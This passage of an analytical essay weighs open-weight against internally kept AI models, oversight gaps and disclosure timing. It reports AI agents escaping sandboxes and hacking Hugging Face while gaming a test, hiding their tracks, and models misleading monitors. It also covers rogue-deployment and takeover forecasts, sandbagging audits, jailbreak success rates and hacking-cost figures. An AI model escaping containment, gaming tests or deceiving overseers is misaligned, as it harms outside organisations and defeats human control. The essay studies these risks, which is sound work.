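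Betley's team needed fine-tuning access, but not open weights, to discover this in GPT-4o. Explaining the finding took more access. OpenAI could examine GPT-4o's internals, but outsiders who wanted to study the mechanism had to use open models.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) concerns a security flaw in closed services, so this research did not need open weights either. Several companies hide their models' reasoning from users, and the flaw let outsiders recover it. A researcher named Green disclosed the vulnerability in May 2026 but said that the companies did not acknowledge any security implications. The paper describes how another team then extracted 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords, from hidden reasoning in public datasets. The team told the companies before publishing. All of the model providers acknowledged the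 report, and the attacks then stopped working. The leaked passwords may have made the danger harder to dismiss.

Openness sometimes creates the problems that outsiders find. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that a lone researcher used AI agents to identify participants in interviews that Anthropic had published. The researcher told Anthropic and withheld the details needed to repeat the work. If Anthropic had kept the interviews private, outsiders could not have found the problem, but the participants would have been safer.

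### Whether results from open models carry over to closed ones

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on two closed models from OpenAI and two open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. As a control, they also trained each model on secure code. They then asked each of eight open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

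| Model | Weights | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | Open | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | Open | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The effect appeared in all four models, so a researcher who had found it in Qwen3 would have been right to worry about GPT-4.1. But the size of the drop varied widely, and the largest was in a closed model. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on secure code produced a drop about a third as large as insecure code did, which suggests that fine-tuning itself did some of the damage. The training methods differed between the OpenAI and Qwen models, so the scores don't show whether open or closed models are more vulnerable in general. Costa and Vicente examined activations only in Qwen3, where internal representations of different characters became less varied after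 insecure-code training. The same may be true of GPT-4.1, but only OpenAI can examine that model's activations.

Failure rates found in open-weight models are less likely to hold for proprietary ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested how often models controlling a care robot violated safety rules. The median rate was 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 proprietary ones. Someone who tested only open-weight models would have greatly overestimated how often proprietary ones violate the rules. Some proprietary models were exceptions, such as an old version of GPT-3.5, which violated the rules 93.3% of the time.

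Open models also lag behind the best proprietary models, by 6 to 12 months according to research cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Researchers can study them to learn how a type of fault works, but if a dangerous ability appears only in the strongest systems, these researchers may encounter it months after the companies do.

### Obstacles to independent testing

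AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid reverse engineering and attempts to bypass safeguards, although many safety tests require one or the other. A researcher who breaks the terms may lose their account and could face legal action. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that companies offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term differently, to mean reduced penalties for companies that audit themselves, promptly disclose any violations and correct them. Lower penalties could lead companies to disclose more, but they wouldn't protect an outsider who found the violation first.

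A company can also interfere with research without banning anyone. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on its use for AI research. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected users could easily include researchers who study how models are built, and they might mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could do. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it withdrew the policy. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request.

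Well-meant safeguards can cause similar confusion. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found signs that OpenAI was applying extra moderation to fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini. The moderation may have made these models safer, but it also made the effects of fine-tuning harder to measure.

Hosted models change over time, too. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. With open weights, a researcher can keep a fixed copy and run it without hidden filters or instructions.

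Querying a model can be very cheap. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer-treatment decisions, at a cost of $2.07 and $3.73 for two open-weight models and $20.68 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Studying a large model's internals is much more expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which already needed at least $200,000 worth of chips. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out that limited computing power restricts who can take part even when a model is open.

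### Whether more observers make more discoveries

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists a "broader evaluator pool" among the benefits of open weights. A larger pool helps more when its members work differently from one another. Suppose each research team has a 20% chance of finding a particular fault. If ten teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But if they all rely on the same tool, which can detect only a fifth of faults, the chance stays at 20% however many teams use it. Real research falls between these two cases.

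The experiment by Taylor and colleagues suggests that new methods can matter more than extra effort. A team of three or four people from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners spent 160 hours of work trying to identify which of five models were sandbagging. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and probed activations, but found only one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, which the opposing team had trained to behave oddly. Once they were allowed to train the models, they found the second sandbagger within another 80 hours, though they still classified only two of the five models correctly. A second team with the original tools might well have made the same mistakes.

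More data of the same kind may not help either. When Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on one type of lie, with full access and all the data they had, the detectors scored 0.99 on that type but averaged only 0.67 on new types. Adding more examples of the original type made them slightly worse, on average, at detecting the new ones. On one kind of lie, in which a model chose a different answer under pressure, they did no better than guessing. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models in which researchers have planted hidden behaviours, so anyone can check what an auditing tool misses. But if everyone tunes their tools to the same planted behaviours, the tools may end up with the same blind spots.

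The models under study may also be too similar. In the cancer-treatment test, the open-weight models GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6-Plus agreed on about 80% of verdicts, so testing both revealed less than testing two unrelated models would have. Bostrom had warned that openness could lead different laboratories to build on the same code and so repeat the same flaw. Similarity does help with early warning, because a fault found in one such model is a good reason to check the others.

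Observers with different access are less likely to miss the same problems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. Outsiders thought of the unusual experiment that revealed emergent misalignment, and OpenAI had the access needed to explain the result.

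## Models used only inside the companies

Outside researchers need some access to a model to find its faults, and they rarely have any to the strongest models that companies keep for themselves. This matters more because a model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as several did in 2026. Outsiders who first examine a model at its release may be too late to prevent such harm.

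### How a model can cause harm before release

Companies' safety policies have concentrated on testing models before releasing them to the public. In January 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this is too late. METR said that testing before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices because the main risk is to the consumer, whereas a powerful AI model can endanger the public even if it has no customers.

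The first danger is that someone could steal a model's weights and run it without any of the company's safeguards. METR pointed out that this risk begins as soon as the weights exist and continues even if the company stops using the model. Testing the model's behavior does little to reduce this risk.

Staff could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR doubted that society would want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems.

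A company could also lose control of a model. An AI agent that pursues aims nobody gave it might copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. This could happen during training, long before the company runs any pre-release tests.

Finally, a model might do flawed work on its successor. METR worried about agents sabotaging AI research, and Patel describes agents that corrupt the next model's training data or leave weaknesses in the environments meant to contain it. A model can also pass on a flaw by accident, as GPT-5.5's inherited fondness for goblins showed.

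METR still wanted companies to test models before release. It also wanted them to test models before widespread internal use, forecast their abilities before training, and secure the weights of one model before building a stronger one. It did not ask companies to publish everything. Keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft, and METR compared responsible disclosure of AI capabilities to that of software flaws, which researchers don't announce as soon as they find them.

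But METR thought that people exposed to a risk should know what the company is doing about it. Knowing about a capability can also protect them. For example, people who know that AI can produce a photorealistic image of any scene can distrust the images they see. This supports Bostrom's view that outsiders can benefit from knowing what a system can do even if they don't have its code.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments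 to become substantially more robust within months.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents were looking for answers to the test, but the intrusion did not improve their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the grading system would reject it.

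OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the channel or understand its significance. They fixed the weaknesses they found, and the tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems a few days later.

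The first public warning of the intrusion came on 16 July from its victim, Hugging Face, which did not know where the attack had come from. OpenAI had not yet noticed its own part in it. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents, and the next day they connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

This was roughly seven weeks after OpenAI's own team had seen the first signs. In terms of the early-warning argument, someone exposed to the model had noticed a problem, but the people in charge did not stop the tests in response. More testers inside the company would not necessarily have changed this. A duty to report the May observations to an outside body might have, if that body had asked the right questions.

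Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue has a commercial interest in openness, since his company's business is sharing models. The breach supports prompt disclosure, because an earlier warning would have given Hugging Face a chance to prepare. It is a weaker argument for releasing the model, because that would have given many more people a system capable of the same attack.

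A second case shows what a company can learn from internal use alone. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role at Hugging Face, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited use by staff. Pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. According to Axios, the model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code. The company suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. OpenAI usually cites such lessons as a reason for iterative deployment. It learned this one without any public users, although the model's mistake did reach a public website.

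### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing some of its training for two weeks in late July and August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the pause. It also disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run or internal use in which models had access to tools.

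The company then expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they would be expected to pause the work.

The new controls failed about a month after OpenAI announced them. On 20 September, a model being tested got unauthorised internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

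OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the company had acknowledged dozens of other incidents since July. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some its agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

The table shows how long outsiders waited for news of the main events at OpenAI.

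| Event | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 20 July, with early signs in late May | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| First training pause | Late July | 18 August | OpenAI |
| Unauthorised internet access | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI |
| End of the second pause | 1 October | 24 October | News reports |

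OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, but was slower to explain when it had stopped and restarted training. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Outsiders could therefore judge whether the new controls were good enough only after OpenAI had begun relying on them. The table can't include undisclosed incidents, so these delays may be shorter than is typical.

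Outsiders can sometimes detect an unreleased model from its activity on the internet. In the week of OpenAI's September disclosure, the independent research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn could not establish whether this was part of the incident OpenAI had described, and the company didn't respond to questions about it. Outsiders can detect a model this way only after it has escaped, and they learn little about a model that stays inside the company and does bad research.

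OpenAI's position has since moved closer to METR's. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, an "aspirational north star".

### Missing safeguards inside the companies

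Other companies' unreleased models also attacked outsiders. Anthropic said in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. In early August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

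Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, argued at a briefing on 29 September that missing safeguards may have contributed to some of the recent incidents. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's warning that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan also suspected that the tests companies publish before a release don't represent how they have actually used the model. If so, a system card could describe the public product accurately but leave readers with a poor picture of the risks its developer has already taken.

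Chan did not link his claim to a specific incident, but the companies' statements support part of it. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its models had been running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

Companies have a legitimate reason to remove a model's refusals during testing. To find out the most damage a model could do, testers need it to attempt the task, and a model that refuses may only appear harmless. But this means a company may be running its most capable model with its weakest safeguards. In this case, testing before release, which was supposed to protect the public, caused the harm. Testers can still remove a model's refusals if they have strong isolation and monitoring around it, but OpenAI lacked both in July.

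Investigating an incident afterwards is also difficult, so even a company that intends to disclose everything may not know what its model did. Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable".

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

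Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a broader argument against private development in April 2025. His essay, the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, concerns AGI, which he defined as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance that a company would build one before 2030. Most of his steps are forecasts:

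1. A frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before the public hears of it. This was his guess about the situation at the time.
2. Companies will tighten security and divide their staff into isolated teams, and AI will do more of the research, so fewer people will need to know about the strongest system. This is a forecast.
3. Leaders will keep AGI secret for longer than earlier models while using it to build stronger ones. They will fear public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. This is also a forecast.
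4. A few dozen people will therefore be responsible for finding out whether the system is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials will decide which of their concerns to take seriously. This follows if the forecasts about secrecy are right.
5. The most likely result is a superhuman system that is misaligned but that this group believes to be safe. This is the most speculative forecast.
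6. If the system turns out to be safe after all, the same group will have unprecedented power. It could use the AI to take over the government, or for something less extreme, such as avoiding prosecution for earlier recklessness.

Kokotajlo compared this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Secrecy can therefore keep a country's own legislators ignorant while a foreign rival finds out. Kokotajlo had once thought openness would make companies race harder, but he now expected them to race anyway.

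Kokotajlo's argument that a small group could end up with a misaligned system depends on a distinction between two kinds of fault. People can notice and correct the first kind, but the second leads the system to prevent correction. He expected a hurried project to have at least a few faults of the second kind, and one may be enough once a very capable system has wide access. A small group under pressure is more likely to miss such a fault or explain it away. He said he was not confident in the argument as a whole.

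Kokotajlo's prediction that companies would stay silent looks too simple so far. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks, and said so publicly by 18 August. On 1 September, still before releasing the model, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. Companies also like to show off, a motive to which Kokotajlo gave little weight. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. However, Mills also reports that the companies' internal models have yet to surpass humans in virtually every field, so Kokotajlo's forecast about AGI itself remains untested.

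The few dozen judges have had some outside help. METR examined internal models at four companies and investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. But the companies let these outsiders in voluntarily. Any of the four could have withdrawn from METR's assessment without the public finding out, until that company approved the release of its private information. Kokotajlo's worry about small groups seems well founded after July, when one OpenAI team's observations failed to alert the leaders handling the response.

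The Hugging Face agents did pursue aims that OpenAI hadn't intended, and they apparently tried to hide it. But people caught them within weeks, a milder outcome than the hidden misalignment Kokotajlo predicted. His forecast about power is still untested.

### How large the gap has been

The gap between a model's internal and public availability has no obvious start or end. It could start when training finishes or when staff begin using the model, and end when the company announces the model, when selected partners get it, or when anyone can use it.

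Anthropic first let staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on 24 February 2026. It published the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April, 42 days later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the internal lead as at least six weeks. That is about half of Kokotajlo's lower figure of three months, but he was counting from when a capability first exists, which must be earlier than the first day of internal use. The gap before public use was also longer than six weeks, because Anthropic initially restricted the model to partners working on cyber defence.

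OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months, which is in the middle of Kokotajlo's range. Some models, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, are never released, so for these it makes more sense to measure how long a public model takes to become equally capable. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of METR's findings, says that the internal models METR tested were not significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models of 19 May. That would put the companies' lead at two or three months, though the documented models include Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use.

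These figures suggest a gap of between six weeks and six months for the models we know about. They are too few to show a trend, and they predate the autumn of 2026. The sources Mills quotes say that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones at that time, but they give no measurements.

### Why Patel expects the gap to widen

Patel argues that the gap will grow even if the delay before release stays the same, because models will improve more during that delay. If AI doubles the pace of research, a three-month delay leaves the public about as far behind as a six-month delay did before.

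He also expects the delay to grow, because releasing a model takes a lot of work. A company has to build filters and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but its researchers don't need, such as making animated videos or designing slides. This work slows down recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build stronger systems that then do the same.

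Releases may also become unpopular. Patel thinks that AI could begin to automate some white-collar jobs from start to finish within a year or two. If each new model then threatened another group of workers, a company might expect public anger or government action after every release, and avoid both by using its models only internally. The reward for releasing a model would also shrink, because the first company to reach superintelligence could earn far more in the long run than from selling today's models a little more widely.

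This is a plausible account of what a company with a secure lead and plenty of money would do. Many of the AI researchers interviewed earlier in 2026 expected the same. But a company also needs money to reach superintelligence, and customers can switch to a rival that releases a better model. The incentive to hold back the best models should therefore be strongest for a leader that can raise money without selling access to them.

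Safety concerns can also widen the gap. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

By November some employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the newest models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. One option under discussion was to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

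The public learned of this from a journalist and her unnamed sources. Anonymity makes their claims hard to check, and worried people may be more willing to talk. But she had many sources, and the companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that its responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

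Anthropic's reply is essentially METR's argument from January 2025. Patel goes further, arguing that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its own successor. He compares a company that keeps such a model in-house to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park, so leaves it at home with the baby. He thinks the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model do AI research.

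A model that is unfit for release because people might misuse it could still be reasonably safe with trusted staff. A company can vet a few hundred researchers but not millions of strangers, some of whom will keep trying until the model helps them build a weapon. But vetting staff doesn't stop a model from deceiving its monitors or breaking out of its test environment. If the employees are right that their newest models do these things, keeping the models inside the company leaves them close to the systems where they could do the most damage, with far fewer people watching.

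## Warning defenders without helping attackers

A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself can still tell outsiders what the model can do. Banks, hospitals and software makers can then prepare before anyone attacks them with a similar model. But attackers read announcements too, and some ways of informing the public also give everyone the capability.

### How disclosure and release affect warning time

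Warning time is the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when it reaches people who would misuse it. Suppose a company's internal model becomes able to break into well-protected networks in month 0, and a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model in month 10. How much warning defenders get then depends on what the company does.

| What the company does | Defenders learn of the capability | Misusers get it | Warning time |
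|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Month 10 | Month 10 | None |
| Discloses the capability in month 6 | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Discloses the capability in month 0 | Month 0 | Month 10 | 10 months |
| Publishes the weights in month 0 | Month 0 | Month 0 | None |

Disclosing a capability and releasing the model can therefore have opposite effects on warning time, although people call both of them openness.

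An announcement may also spur rivals on, as Bostrom feared, by showing them that the effort can succeed. Suppose disclosure in month 0 leads the rival to finish in month 7 instead of month 10. Defenders face attacks three months sooner, but they still get seven months' warning, compared with four if disclosure came in month 6. Early disclosure would give less warning than late disclosure only if it sped the rival up by more than six months.

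Theft can make the warning time negative. If a spy copies the weights in month 2 and the company waits until month 6 to warn defenders, the warning comes four months after the theft. Defenders also need enough time to act on a warning. A hospital that takes eight months to replace vulnerable equipment can finish in time with ten months' notice but not with four.

### The misuse objection to open weights

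The main safety objection to open weights is that they give attackers a capability permanently. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made this case early and in detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open-sourcing had so far done much more good than harm, and thought existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to open-source, "at least initially".

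Part of their argument is that safeguards don't last once a model's weights are published. Anyone with enough skill can remove the model's refusals or fine-tune it to add dangerous abilities, so the developer can't assume that the original model's test results will still apply.

Publication is also irreversible. A developer who discovers a serious flaw can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it, and people exploiting the flaw have good reason to keep the old one.

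Third, Seger and colleagues thought that open-sourcing traditional software helps defenders more than attackers. They expected the opposite for highly capable AI models, because finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, the flaws are often difficult to fix, and many products built on the model may never receive the fixes.

Attackers have the advantage in some areas whatever the developer does. An intruder needs only one weak point in a network, while its owner has to protect all of them. A biological attack could be worse still, because no software update can protect people from a new pathogen. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to consider staged release or supervised access for researchers instead of open release, and wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough.

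Two things have changed since 2023. First, open-weight models have acquired some of the abilities that caused concern then, at least in hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, can build complete cyber exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison suits their employer. However, British government testers found something similar with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task until they asked again.

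Second, a single company's decision to withhold a model matters less than it did. Several developers now publish models that are only months behind the best closed ones, so withholding a model delays the spread of its abilities but rarely prevents it. Anyone who defends withholding a model on these grounds has to explain who will use the delay and for what.

### Marginal risk and the balance between attack and defence

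Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. Suppose 100 criminal groups would use a certain hacking ability, and 90 can already get it from another model. A new release with the same ability gives it to at most ten more groups, although all 100 may use the release. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge the risks of open models this way.

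Price is part of the comparison, because an attack that was possible but expensive may become cheap. British government testers spent about $85 on each attempt to break into a simulated company network with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. They put the cost of an attempt of the same length at $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network.

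If developers decide what to release by marginal risk, comparing each model with the one that came out a month earlier, each release may look harmless while the total danger grows a great deal over a year. A regulator would therefore need to track the total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

The question of whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more predates the argument about open weights. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe listed the factors that decide it for AI research. These include how likely attackers are to get the knowledge without the publication, and how well defenders can understand it and use it to fix the problem. Publication helps defenders most when attackers already know the secret and a fix is quick, and does the most harm when attackers would not have found it and no fix is available.

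Defenders needed an open model after the Hugging Face break-in. The company's investigators wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked their requests because the records contained real attack commands. Safeguards had not blocked OpenAI's agents in this way. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private.

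Clem Delangue of Hugging Face said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The investigation shows that defenders sometimes need a model without the usual refusals, but that doesn't mean everyone should have one. Hosting companies could approve emergency access for known investigators or give them a private copy in advance.

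### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The delay a company gains by withholding a model depends largely on how soon others publish an equally capable one. Researchers have measured this most carefully for hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis of this gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or finding flaws in a website. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

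AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The American government's testers at CAISI reached a similar result. Their *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and to GPT-5.2 in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed GLM-5.3 using an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many test scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the institute's earlier estimates for general ability. The newest measurement is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs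 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026).

| Who measured it | When | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
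| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months |

The estimates come from different tests, so the table doesn't show a reliable trend. They could also be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. This criticism applies less to AISI, which builds its own tests. AISI's July figures may instead be slightly too high, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. Its simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company.

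These lags are measured from one release to another. A company could give more warning by disclosing a capability when its staff first use the model. For Claude Mythos Preview, this would have added the six weeks between when staff first used it and when it was announced.

Even if the lag stays the same, the danger can grow, because both the leading models and the downloadable ones keep improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards turned off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, which OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. If the lag remains at four to seven months, people may be able to download a model this capable in the first half of 2027.

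### A mathematical model of who withholding delays

Even without a rival's open weights, an intelligence agency might get a substitute for a withheld model by stealing the weights or building its own model, while a volunteer who maintains a small software project has to wait. Withholding could therefore delay the volunteer more than the agency. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models when this happens and whether it justifies release.

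Commey considers a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. There are three groups outside it: sophisticated adversaries, defenders, and opportunists who misuse whatever is easy to get. The laboratory can choose one of four policies:

- It can keep the model under controlled access.
- It can give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later.
- It can publish the weights immediately with safeguards.
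- It can publish the weights immediately with few restrictions.

If the laboratory withholds the model, adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. In each group, the chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long the group has already been looking. The waiting times are then exponential, with rates λ_S for the sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for the defenders. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is:

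1 − e^(−λt)

Immediate release raises this chance to 1. If the model's usefulness to a group is q, release therefore adds this much expected capability at time t:

q × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining a substitute are 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a model had been withheld for one year, adversaries would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Immediate release would have raised the chance of access by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release therefore benefits defenders more, because adversaries were more likely to get a substitute without it. Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access whenever their rate, λ_S, is greater than the defenders' rate, λ_D.

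That alone doesn't justify release, because release can still help adversaries more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them as it is to defenders, and release adds 0.68 units of capability for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders. Release also helps opportunists, who gain nearly the full capability from it because they have almost no other way to get it.

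To rank the policies, Commey calculates the total welfare from each one:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

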